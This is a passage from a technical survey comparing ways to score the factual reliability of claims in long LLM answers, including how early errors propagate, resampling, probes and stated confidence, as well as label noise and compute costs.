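Chakrabarti ran all the models with reasoning switched off, and evidence on whether reasoning reduces errors is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which reasoning models tended to amplify errors in their chains of thought instead of correcting them, and it cites higher hallucination rates on factual questions. But in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found, in 58 sources, no matched comparison establishing that a specific change improved reasoning while making a model less reliable on facts. Reasoning models may hallucinate more in some tests for other reasons, such as differences in training data.

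Early errors also matter in research agents, which search for information and write reports over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links later errors to the earlier ones they appear to build on. In the Google and OpenAI systems it tested, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the early stage of the work.

### Corrupting and repairing earlier items

Researchers have to change the earlier text to separate the effect of earlier errors from that of a hard subject or a long answer. Amit and colleagues did this with SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), the benchmark of single-answer tasks they used for the within-answer results described earlier. Its six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing Kronecker products (another matrix operation), predicting the output of Python code, deducing logical truth values, translating DNA sequences, and listing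 all the words of a given kind in a text. These tasks contain about 55,000 items, and a program can generate new problems that were not in any model's training data.

Across more than 50 models, errors were more common after earlier errors. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the following items were right.

The researchers tested whether this link was causal on the DNA task. The model has to replace each letter with its partner, exchanging A with T and C with G. The right letter depends only on the prompt, so the researchers could change earlier letters in the answer without changing what should come next. The experiment had four steps:

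1. Take the model's own answer up to a chosen position and leave the prompt as it is.
2. Corrupt some of the earlier letters by making right ones wrong, or repair some by making wrong ones right.
3. Have the model write the next letter again.
4. Compare the result with what the model writes at the same position after its unaltered answer.

The table shows the average effects on the probability that the next letter is right. The last column gives the estimated effect of going from no correct letters to all correct letters in that part of the answer. The estimates for the whole answer and for the last ten letters each adjust for changes in the other.

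| Part of the answer changed | Repair | Corruption | From none correct to all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier letters | +0.08 | −0.21 | +0.37 |
| Last ten letters | +0.03 | −0.16 | +0.19 |

Corrupting the whole preceding answer did 2.6 times as much harm as repairing it did good. For the last ten letters, the ratio was 6.6. The correctness of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. If the same is true of prose, a method that checks only the previous sentence or two will miss much of the influence of earlier errors.

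Longer answers were also less accurate, even with the same share of correct letters before the target. The effect was large, although Amit and colleagues describe it as limited. When all earlier letters were correct, the estimated chance of a correct next letter fell from 0.92 at the beginning to about 0.23 at the greatest lengths. About 95% of the decline came in the first 67 letters. The researchers didn't vary length experimentally, so this is a correlation.

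It isn't clear how far these results apply to factual prose. To find the next letter, a model has to keep its place in the sequence, perhaps by matching its output to the prompt. Corrupted letters could make it lose its place, a problem with no obvious equivalent in a biography. But some claims in prose may be more sensitive to earlier errors, because they depend on each other in a way the letters in the DNA task don't. Corwin's state, for example, depends on her city. The researchers also inserted random errors, unlike a model's natural errors. Even within SALT, the link between earlier and later errors was weaker for code and stronger for Kronecker products.

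Reasoning didn't seem to make models more resistant to earlier errors. As the share of earlier errors rose, accuracy fell in much the same way for reasoning models and ordinary ones, with or without step-by-step prompts. These comparisons cover only errors in the final answer, not in the reasoning before it.

### Confidence from the start of an answer to the end

If accuracy falls over the course of an answer, confidence should fall with it. In SALT, token probabilities did not fall enough. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answers to more than 0.5 near the end.

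Ranking also gets worse over longer portions of a biography. Fadeeva and colleagues computed the AUROC of CCP and other scores for the first two sentences, the first five and the whole biography, and it fell for every method as they included more sentences. The larger groups also contain the earlier sentences, so the AUROC for the last sentences alone was probably even lower than for the whole biography.

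Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones, and the share of true claims did fall as the biographies went on. This ordering could explain the result without snowballing. Testing the two explanations would require comparing claims of similar difficulty at different positions, or applying interventions like those in SALT to real biographies.

Other confidence signals change differently over the course of an answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* divides the claims in each answer, in order, into five equal parts. When models judged their own claims, average confidence fell steadily from the first part to the last. When confidence was measured by resampling, it was lowest in the middle. The paper's explanation is that biographies tend to open and close with general statements, such as that the person was famous, which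 recur in most of the new answers, while the middle covers details of life and career, and different answers include different ones. The paper contrasts its results with an earlier study that used token probabilities and found that confidence rose as the text went on.

A single warning threshold can therefore treat parts of an answer differently for reasons unrelated to truth. If the confidence scores come from resampling, it would flag many true details in the middle of the answer that the model rarely mentions. It could miss errors near the end if the scores come from token probabilities. A developer can check for this by splitting each answer into fifths and comparing the average score with the share of true claims at each position.

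### Fabrication for consistency

Resampling corrects the score for Oklahoma only because Corwin's birthplace varies between answers. When most answers contain the same error, as with Rory Byrne's profession in the earlier example from *IUQ*, each may also include an invented career that fits it. The agreement between the answers then makes the false story look more reliable.

The faithfulness score described earlier measures how far models' separate short answers contradict their long ones, with 1 meaning no contradictions. On biographies, the average was 0.93 for GPT-4o, 0.82 for Llama 3.3, and between 0.68 and 0.70 for Qwen2, Gemma 3 and Mistral. On the LongFact questions, which cover better-known subjects, all five scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Faithfulness also varied more from claim to claim within the biographies, which suggests that models often mix invented details with facts they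 know.

These figures measure contradictions but don't identify their cause. A model that is unsure of a date may give different dates in its long and short answers even if neither date was chosen to be consistent with an earlier claim. Each model also judged its own contradictions, so part of the difference between models may come from how strictly they judged.

### Scoring a claim without its context

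The most direct remedy is to show the model the claim without the rest of the answer, so that the mention of Tulsa can't raise its confidence that "Ada Corwin was born in Oklahoma". But in the tests in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, models usually ranked claims better when they also saw the passage or the prompt. This context also lowered the ECE in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

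These averages cover all claims, and most claims don't follow from an earlier error. Context may therefore help more than it harms on average, even if removing it helps with the claims that do follow from one. A sensible compromise is to give the model the user's original question, which identifies the subject, but not the answer.

Rewriting a claim to make it self-contained can add an earlier error to it. Suppose an answer wrongly says that the geologist Ada Corwin was born in Tulsa. If the program that splits the answer into claims turns "She studied at Yale" into "Ada Corwin, the geologist from Tulsa, studied at Yale", the model will be given the false birthplace when it judges the claim about Yale. Any detail added to identify a person should come from the user's question or a reliable source, not from the answer being checked.

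### Asking again in a fresh session

The direct questions described in the section on resampling can also test a claim separately from the answer it appeared in, provided they don't contain the error. For example, "Which school in Tulsa did Ada Corwin attend?" would contain the error because it is based on the false birthplace. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions with false assumptions, such as which linguist invented the lightbulb, led models to hallucinate.

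In tests, asking a model about a claim separately often exposes an error, but not when the model makes the same error outside the original answer. For example, GPT-4 incorrectly wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. When asked separately, it repeated the claim and added a graduation year, 1917.

### Lowering the scores of dependent claims

A system can also keep its original scores and reduce those of claims that follow a doubtful one. *IUQ* gives each claim a weight based on its own unfaithfulness and that of the claims before it:

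W(c_i) = Σ_{j≤i} (1 − F(c_j)) × e^{−λ(i−j)}

F(c_j) is the faithfulness of claim j, and λ controls how quickly the claim's influence fades. A higher weight means less confidence in a claim. If the influence halves with each claim and the Tulsa claim has a faithfulness of 0.40, it adds 0.60 to its own weight, 0.30 to the next claim's weight and 0.15 to the weight of the claim after that.

The gain was small, and two other ways of passing on doubt made the ranking worse. The average AUROC on biographies was 0.849 without passing on doubt, 0.835 when the doubt's influence faded linearly, and 0.812 when the doubt simply accumulated.

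One likely reason is that the distance between two claims in the text is a poor guide to whether one depends on the other. The claim after the birthplace might be about a prize that has nothing to do with Tulsa, while a claim ten sentences later might say that Corwin returned to Oklahoma to teach. A better method would first work out which claims depend on which. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* does this for errors in research agents, partly by testing whether one claim implies another, but it uses the links to trace errors rather than to adjust scores.

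With such links, a white-box system could apply the formula from the start of this section. It would replace "Tulsa" with each of the model's other candidates, record the probability of "Oklahoma" each time, and average the results, weighting each by its candidate's probability. If the alternatives were mostly Denver and Boulder, both in Colorado, the score for Oklahoma would fall from 0.98 to about 0.42.

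A doubtful premise doesn't always make the next claim doubtful. Suppose the model had given 0.40 to Tulsa, 0.50 to Oklahoma City and 0.10 to Denver, and that either of the first two cities would lead it to write "Oklahoma" with a probability of 0.98. The score for the state would then be at least 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88, even though the model was very unsure of the city. A rule that lowered the score of every claim after a doubtful one would needlessly put a warning on Oklahoma.

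## Which signals separate true from false claims best

Agreement across resampled answers has the best record on factual prose in several studies that compared confidence signals fairly, by scoring the same claims against the same labels. Trained probes may be better still, but studies have mostly compared them with weaker forms of resampling.

### Resampling, questions and stated confidence

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) each answered 900 prompts. Of these, 500 asked for biographies and 400 asked for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model then answered every prompt ten more times. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC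 across the five models, using the best method in each family:

| Signal | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph-based scores | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Question-based scores | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Claim-response entailment beat stated confidence for every model on both sets of prompts, by 0.04 to 0.17. Stated confidence beat the question-based scores on science and geography, but the two were almost level on biographies, averaging 0.64 and 0.63.

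The graph-based scores' tiny lead on biographies is weak evidence in their favour, because the researchers tested five centrality measures and the table shows whichever did best for each model. This selection favours a family with many variants. Plain entailment didn't need it, since it always came first in its family. Plain entailment also had the highest PR-AUC, with true claims as the positive class, in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

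### Asking larger models

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares two types of confidence. It calls resampling "generative", because the model writes new answers, and asking the model "discriminative", because the model judges a claim that already exists. The tests covered seven open models, with biographies, the LongFact questions and subjects from WildHallu. GPT-4o labelled the claims with evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search. The table gives the average AUROC for the three smallest models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters:

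| Score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new answers that support the claim | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, ignoring answers that don't mention it | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| P(True), with the passage or prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The second row suggests that a resampling score should count answers that don't mention a claim as evidence against it. Leaving those answers out lowered AUROC by between 0.17 and 0.19, far more than the difference between resampling and P(True). This fits the earlier example of the invented medal, which other biographies would omit but rarely contradict.

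Asking a model how confident it is works better in larger models, while resampling works about as well or slightly worse. On LongFact, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.67 with Llama 3 8B to 0.74 with Llama 3 70B, while that of resampling fell from 0.77 to 0.74. In the two largest models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, stated confidence was slightly ahead on LongFact and WildHallu, but resampling was still ahead on biographies, by 0.09 and 0.12.

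Resampling can beat stated confidence even in today's much larger models. Bouchard and colleagues tested newer models and found resampling ahead every time, so size alone doesn't determine which signal works better. The subject and wording of the question probably matter too.

### What combining two signals gains

The same study combined resampling with stated confidence for Llama 3 8B. Its best formula starts from a weighted average of the two scores, A and B, and adjusts the weight according to how much they disagree:

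C = α′A + (1 − α′)B, where α′ = α + γ(B − A)

Multiplying this out gives a simpler form:

C = αA + (1 − α)B − γ(B − A)²

The combined score is the weighted average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose resampling gives the false claim about Utrecht a score of 0.39 and the model states a confidence of 0.85. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the average is 0.62, the penalty is 0.02 and the combined score is 0.60.

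| Score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.820 |
| Stated confidence | 0.711 | 0.669 | 0.798 |
| Product of the two | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.870 |
| Weighted average | 0.844 | 0.799 | 0.870 |
| Weighted average with penalty | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.883 |

Combining the two signals with fitted weights improved on resampling alone by 0.02 to 0.06. Most of this gain came from using both signals rather than from the weights, since multiplying the signals did nearly as well. Multiplying also needs no labelled data. The gain was largest on WildHallu, where the two signals were almost equally good. Combining two ways of asking did not improve calibration. Scores of the same type correlated more closely with each other than with scores of the other type, which is presumably why combining the two types worked better.

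### Token probabilities and the effect of reasoning

On SALT, the benchmark of tasks with a single correct output, Amit and colleagues found that token-based scores were significantly better than stated confidence at both ranking and calibration. The sum of the log-probabilities, which gives the same order as the product of the token probabilities, ranked items best. The significance tests were paired across models and tasks, so they show that the advantage was consistent but not how large it was.

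This result may not carry over to prose. A number in a matrix can be written in only one way, so its token probability reflects little of the uncertainty about wording and topic that CCP tries to remove when it scores a biography.

To measure the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same architecture and size, and also prompted the ordinary models to work step by step. Reasoning raised precision, the share of items that were right, by 78% and improved the ECE by 61%, but it lowered the AUROC by 23%. These changes are relative, so a 23% fall would take an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.62. Prompting had a small effect, and training a model to reason had a much larger one. Calibration improved because accuracy rose, and reasoning had no significant effect on the ECE once the analysis accounted for accuracy.

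One possible explanation is that the scores cover only the final answer. A model that has already worked out a number in its reasoning only has to copy it, so it may assign a probability close to 1 whether the number is right or wrong. The errors that remain after reasoning may also be harder to detect.

A result from Bouchard and colleagues fits the first explanation. They used the average token probability, corrected for length, to rate whole biographies. These ratings had a correlation with the share of true claims of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for each of the two Gemini models, which reason by default. The Gemini models differ from the GPT models in many other ways, so this result is suggestive at best.

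Resampling did not show the same weakness. Claim-response entailment had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.76 on biographies by the two Gemini models, similar to its scores for the other three models. Each new answer comes with new reasoning, so answers can still disagree even when the model assigns a probability near 1 to every word of the final text. Without matched pairs of models, though, it isn't clear that resampling is entirely unaffected.

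### Probes against resampling

In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes performed far better than semantic entropy, perplexity and token entropy on the same names, dates and citations. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the comparison with token entropy and perplexity on Qwen2.5 7B, and probes again did better. Both studies used the same kind of annotations, so the second is not independent evidence that the labels are fair to every method.

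The first study also shows that methods with the same AUROC can differ in practice. For Llama 3.3 70B on LongFact, token entropy and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.71. But with thresholds set to wrongly flag 10% of true entities, semantic entropy caught 39% of the false ones, token entropy caught 30%, and the linear probe caught 65%.

A much less favourable result for probes comes from Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, which presents a software library with more than 30 scoring methods. They tested 15 of these on biographies of 50 people, which contained 1,764 claims by Llama 3 8B and 1,290 by GPT-4o mini. An automatic checker labelled the claims using Google Search. Some of the AUROCs were:

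| Score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.682 | 0.681 |
| P(True) | 0.670 | 0.658 |
| LARS (trained on labelled answers, uses token probabilities) | 0.677 | 0.640 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.651 | not possible |

LARS and SAPLMA, the two methods that learned from labelled answers, did best on trivia questions with Llama but lost their lead on biographies. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia but lost most of its advantage on long answers, as one would expect of a probe trained on short answers, given the poor transfer that Obeso and colleagues found.

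Stated confidence did best here, which seems to contradict Bouchard and colleagues. This is probably because the library adapts short-answer methods by turning each claim into a question. If so, its version of semantic entropy belongs with the question-based scores, which also did no better than stated confidence in the larger study. Claim-response entailment, which did best in the larger study, was not among the 15 methods tested here. The differences between methods are also small given that the sample covers only 50 people and claims about the same person are not independent.

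### Why one study favours small units and another large ones

Bouchard and colleagues found claims easier to rank than sentences in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The best AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 higher for claims. Amit and colleagues found the reverse on SALT: the pooled AUROC was significantly higher for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single items, such as one number in it. The two studies differ in more than the size of the units:

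| | Bouchard and colleagues | Amit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Factual prose | Calculation, code, logic and other exact tasks |
| Smaller unit | Claim | Single item |
| Larger unit | Sentence, about five claims | Line |
| Main signal | Agreement across new answers | Token probabilities |
| Labels | A model reading Wikipedia | Exact match with a computed answer |

The choice of signal could explain much of the conflict, although neither study tests this. A new answer supports a sentence only if it implies every detail in that sentence. Suppose each true detail appears in 80% of new answers and each false one in 20%, independently of the others. A single claim then has an expected score of 0.80 if true and 0.20 if false. A sentence with five true details has an expected score of 0.33, and one with four true details and one false has 0.08. The gap between true and false shrinks from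 0.60 for the claim to 0.25 for the sentence, and five new answers may be too few to detect the smaller gap.

Token probabilities could work better over longer units, because the probability of a single number is noisy and a line's score draws on many tokens. Errors on SALT also tend to follow other errors, so a wrong line may well contain several wrong items, each of which can lower the score.

Bouchard and colleagues also removed subjective claims before testing but kept every sentence, and their sentence labels were less reliable. Scoring the same answers at both sizes with both signals would show how much each difference matters. Until someone does this, small units are the better choice for resampling on factual prose, but they may not suit every signal.

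### How wrong labels lower the AUROC

All the studies of factual prose rely on automatic labels, which are often wrong. In the small checks mentioned earlier, FActScore agreed with people on 77% of claims, and Claude agreed with a person on 84% of entity spans. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

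Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what such errors do to the AUROC. If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence scores, their equation simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of claims labelled true that really are true, and b is the share of claims labelled false that really are false. With perfect labels, a + b − 1 equals 1 and the scores don't change. With worse labels, every method's score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion. The methods stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink and become harder to detect.

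Results for CCP provide a rough test of the formula. On biographies written by Vicuna, CCP's AUROC was 0.66 with FActScore's labels and 0.78 with human labels on a sample of 100 claims. If 77% of FActScore's labels are right in each class, a + b − 1 is 0.54, and the formula converts the 0.78 to 0.65, close to the measured 0.66. The sample is small, but the match suggests that many published AUROCs for claims understate how well the methods work.

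The formula also helps in comparing claims with sentences. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples from four of their models, half labelled true and half false. It agreed with the original labels on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, perhaps because a sentence can be partly right. If GPT-4o's labels are right, adjusting for these error rates reduces the average gap between claims and sentences on biographies from 0.09 to 0.06, so noisier sentence labels would account for about a third of the apparent advantage of claims.

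For the entity probes, the formula and the error rates from the planted-error test imply that even a perfect detector could not reach a measured AUROC above about 0.83, whatever share of the entities is false. Yet the LoRA probe reached 0.90 and the linear probe 0.87. Either Claude's labels are more accurate on real answers than on the planted errors, or the labelling errors are not independent of the probes' scores. The second is quite possible, because the probes were trained on labels that Claude produced in the same way. If those labels taught a probe to detect obscurity, as suggested earlier, this would raise its measured AUROC.

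The probes' lead may still be real. For both Llama models, they also did best on trivia, where the labels come from known answers rather than Claude's searches.

### When a grader and a score share a bias

Grading errors that correlate with the scores can change the ranking of methods. Suppose a method gives short claims high scores and long claims low ones, regardless of whether they are true. If there are four true claims and four false ones, and half of each group are short, the method has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader has trouble with long claims and marks one of the two long true claims as false. The measured AUROC rises to 0.63, although the scores still contain no information about truth. If the grader had marked a short true claim as false instead, the AUROC would have fallen to 0.37.

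Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice. They used eight confidence methods to score four models' short answers to four sets of questions, and changed only the grader. Some of the seven graders measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, which penalizes long answers. The product of token probabilities also penalizes long answers, so it looked better than it should have. Even answer length was a competitive confidence score under these graders, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading.

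Language models also agreed best with people on a sample of 450 answers, so the researchers recommend using them as graders after checking them against human labels. All the studies of factual prose described here already do use them. But a language model can share other biases with a confidence score, especially if the same model produces the score and grades the claims. Bouchard and colleagues checked for this because Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. GPT-4o agreed with Gemini's labels equally often for claims by Gemini 2.5 Flash and claims by GPT-4o, which is somewhat reassuring.

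Grading against Wikipedia could also bias the comparison. A grader that relies on an article may mark a true detail as false because the article omits it. Models probably mention such details less consistently too, so resampling gives them low scores and appears to have caught an error. This would exaggerate the advantage of resampling in the study by Bouchard and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, because resampling also did well in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, where the grader could use Google Search as well as Wikipedia, although a search can also miss obscure facts.

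Two inexpensive checks can reveal shared biases. First, a developer can include each claim's length and how often its subject appears online in the comparison, as if they were confidence scores. If either has an AUROC well away from 0.5, the comparison should be examined more closely. Second, the developer can have people label a few hundred claims and check whether the methods still rank in the same order.

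### The best evidence for each signal

| Signal | AUROC | Test | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (CCP) | 0.66 | Biographies by Mistral 7B, Fadeeva and colleagues | Small 2023 model; reasoning may weaken the signal |
| Agreement across new answers (claim-response entailment) | 0.72–0.79 | Biographies by five models, Bouchard and colleagues | Misses errors that the model repeats |
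| Answers to questions about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | The same biographies | Many claims have no suitable question |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | The same biographies | Depends on the model and the wording of the request |
| Probe on internal states (LoRA) | 0.90 | Entities in LongFact answers by Llama 3.3 70B, Obeso and colleagues | Scores entities rather than claims; the same annotator labelled the training and test data |
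| Resampling combined with stated confidence | 0.85 | Biographies by Llama 3 8B, *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* | Full results for one small model; resampling alone had 0.83 |

Only the three rows that use the same biographies can be ranked against each other. The probe's 0.90 and the 0.79 for resampling come from different models, units and labels, so the difference doesn't show that probes are better.

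The dataset can affect AUROC more than the choice of signal does. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, claim-response entailment had an AUROC of 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 on science and geography. Figures from different studies may not be comparable even when the model and the kind of prompt are the same. On biographies by GPT-4o mini, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 in the study by Bouchard and colleagues and 0.68 in the one by Yaldiz and colleagues. Stated confidence had 0.66 and 0.72, so it led by 0.04 in both studies.

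## What each method costs and what access it needs

A confidence method can be expensive to set up, use a lot of compute on each answer, or take a long time to show its scores. Resampling needs almost no setup but multiplies the compute needed for each answer. Probes and specially trained models add little compute per answer, but someone must first pay for labels and training.

### Scoring one answer with 25 claims

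Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for the extra work that each kind of resampling needs. They count *generations*, meaning requests to a language model, and entailment checks, in which an entailment model compares two texts:

| Method | Extra generations | Entailment checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | m + 1 | m × N |
| Graph-based scores | 3m + 1 | m × U |
| Question-based scores | (Q × (k + 1) + 1) × N + 1 | k × Q × N |

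N is the number of claims in the answer, m is the number of new answers, and U is the number of distinct claims across all of them. For question-based scores, Q is the number of questions per claim, and the model answers each question once and then k more times. The final 1 in each formula is for the request that splits the original answer into claims.

To check an answer with 25 claims against ten new answers, claim-response entailment needs 11 generations and 10 × 25 = 250 checks. A graph needs 31 generations, because a language model also has to split each new answer into claims and merge them into a common list. In the study's tests, that list had about three times as many claims as the original answer, so the graph would have about 75 distinct claims and need about 750 checks.

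With one question per claim and five repeat answers, question-based scoring needs seven generations for each claim, one to write the question and six to answer it. The total is 7 × 25 + 1 = 176 generations and 125 checks. (The study's table of running times lists 250 checks for this method, which doesn't match its formula.)

Using five new answers instead of ten reduces claim-response entailment to 6 generations and 125 checks, usually with almost no loss of accuracy. Matching each claim to its nearest counterpart in ten new answers would take 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 checks. Scoring sentences instead of claims takes much less computation. An answer with 25 claims has about five sentences, so ten new answers require only 50 checks, and ordinary software can split the text into sentences.

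The checks ran on a single T4, a low-end data-centre GPU. Claim-response entailment took about 2.5 hours for each set of 400 or 500 answers, or roughly 20 seconds per answer. At the same speed, checking an answer against five new ones would take 10 seconds, the checks for a graph about a minute, and those for matching claims about eight minutes. These times exclude text generation.

A language model can do the checks instead, as in the most accurate version of SelfCheckGPT. But each check then requires another generation with a whole answer in the prompt, so ten new answers would mean 250 more requests.

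### From counts to prices

The number of generations is a poor measure of how much compute a method uses, because a generation can be a biography or a single word. Biographies in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues averaged 80 to 96 words. Answers to the short questions were meant to be only a name, a place or a thing.

Splitting an answer into claims produces more text than the answer itself, because every claim repeats the subject's name. In an example from the study's splitting prompt, a 27-word sentence about Michael Collins becomes eight claims totaling 61 words.

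The table estimates how many words the models would write for a 100-word answer with 25 claims. It assumes 8 words per claim, 12 per question and 3 per short reply. It also includes stated confidence, assuming a separate request for each claim.

| Method | Extra generations | Generations by the model being scored | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment, ten new answers | 11 | 10 | 1,200 |
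| Claim-response entailment, five new answers | 6 | 5 | 700 |
| Graph-based scores, ten new answers | 31 | 10 | 3,600 |
| Question-based scores | 176 | 150 | 950 |
| Stated confidence | 26 | 25 | 275 |

Question-based scoring requires 16 times as many generations as claim-response entailment with ten new answers, but the models write fewer words in total. The prompts offset some of this saving because services usually charge for input too, though at a lower rate. Each of the 25 requests to write a question includes the full answer, which adds 2,500 words of input.

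Reasoning can reverse which method generates more text. If the model writes 300 words of reasoning before each response, that adds 3,000 words for ten new answers and 45,000 for 150 short replies. Only the model being scored can supply the new answers and short replies, but a cheaper model can split the answers into claims, merge the claims and write the questions.

### Methods that score the original answer

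Multiplying token probabilities takes almost no computation, but CCP also has to run an entailment model. Fadeeva and colleagues timed CCP on 100 biographies by Mistral 7B. An entailment model with 350 million parameters raised the running time from 18.5 seconds to 20.1, which they report as an 8% increase. One with 22 million parameters raised it to 19.1 seconds, a 3% increase that is within the margin of error.

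CCP compares up to ten candidates for each content word, so a 100-word answer can need several hundred checks, more than claim-response entailment needs. Each check is quick because it involves only part of a claim instead of a whole answer, and the test also used faster GPUs than the T4. But in the *MUCH* tests described earlier, CCP's entailment model took longer to run than the main model took to write the answers. The entailment model's share of the running time depends on the software and on how fast the main model writes.

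Shelmanov and colleagues measured several methods on 800 answers by Mistral 7B, with about 24 claims each:

| Method | Added running time | Added GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities, perplexity | 0% | None |
| Maximum entropy | 0.2% | None |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 4.7% | 4 MB |
| Uncertainty head | 4.9% | 40 MB |
| CCP | 8.6% | 1,546 MB |

Both studies left out the time it takes to split answers into claims. Shelmanov and colleagues argue that a small model trained for the task could do this with negligible overhead, but they used GPT-4o. If the model that wrote the answer also split it, splitting would probably take longer than writing, because the list of claims is about twice as long as the answer. The total overhead would then be well over 100%, rather than 5% or 8%.

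The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues don't require splitting the answer into claims. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, compared with about eight billion for the model itself. LoRA probes take more compute if the operator wants to keep the original model's text exactly, because an adapted copy of the model then has to read each answer separately.

### Labels and training

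Shelmanov and colleagues spent about $100 labelling Mistral's answers to 3,300 prompts. The answers contained 57,671 claims, so each label cost less than a fifth of a cent. GPT-4o judged the claims without a search step, which kept the price down but probably made the labels less reliable for obscure facts. The whole project used about $4,000 in requests to language models and an average of 150 GPU hours to train each model, including the search for good settings.

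Obeso and colleagues used web searches to label their data and describe the process as expensive. They published the labels so that other developers could avoid this cost, and found that labels for one model's answers can be used to train probes on other models. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* used this public data to train probes on Qwen2.5 7B. Shelmanov and colleagues also released trained uncertainty heads for several Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Anyone running one of these models may need to pay only for enough labels to test the head on their own kind of text.

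LoVeC, which trains a model to write a score after each sentence, needs more computing power. Zhang and colleagues used about 1,500 hours on A100 GPUs for the whole project, including their comparisons, so one training run would take less. They also tried labelling the DPO training data with Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4o. On WildHallu, the rank correlation with accuracy fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, but the calibration error doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. Both figures were still better than LUQ's, so a developer can do without a stronger model's labels if somewhat worse calibration is acceptable.

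LoVeC was 10 to 20 times faster than methods based on resampling in a test with 792 prompts and Gemma 2 9B on one A100 GPU. It was 20 times faster than LUQ when the model wrote its answers and scores together. Much of the speed advantage depends on how many new answers the other method generates. The study's self-consistency baseline generated ten, and with five the advantage would probably be about half as large.

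Whether setup costs are worthwhile depends on the number of answers:

break-even number of answers = one-off cost / saving per answer

If GPU time costs $2 an hour, training a probe with 150 GPU hours and $100 of labels costs $400. If the probe saves one cent per answer compared with resampling, it recovers that cost after 40,000 answers. This estimate leaves out staff time, and a new version of the model may require the same work again.

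### How long the reader waits

A linear probe can highlight a name as soon as the model has written it. LoVeC gives a score at the end of each sentence. CCP can score a claim only after a splitter has extracted it, and an uncertainty head processes the whole answer before it scores any claim.

Resampling increases computation by a larger factor than delay, because the new answers don't depend on the original and a system with enough capacity can generate all the answers at the same time. Once the original answer is finished, claim-response entailment needs only one more generation, to split it into claims, and then the checks. With five new answers, the checks would take about 10 seconds on a T4 and less on a faster GPU.

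Question-based scoring needs three rounds of generations after the original answer: one to split that answer, one to write all the questions and one to answer them. Requests within each round can run at the same time. A graph built from ten new answers needs 11 rounds, because each of the ten merges uses the list from the previous one. Graphs are therefore a poor choice for live use, although they need far fewer generations than question-based scoring.

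Parallel requests may have to wait if a service limits how many it accepts per minute. Bouchard and colleagues left generation time out of their measurements partly because these limits vary.

### What access each method needs

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Text only | Claim-response entailment, graph-based scores, question-based scores, stated confidence |
| Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Product of token probabilities, perplexity |
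| Probabilities of alternative tokens as well | Entropy, CCP, P(True) from a single reply |
| Internal states | SAPLMA, linear entity probes, uncertainty heads |
| Weights that the developer can train | LoRA probes, LoVeC, CURE |

Each level of access usually includes the ones above it, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can use every method in the table. Users of closed models can often use only the methods in the first row, because many services don't return token probabilities. Estimating P(True) from repeated replies needs only text, but it multiplies the number of requests.

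A probe on an open model can also score a closed model's text, although Obeso and colleagues tested this only on answers by open models. The extra computation is modest because the open model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which is faster than generating an answer.

### Choosing a method

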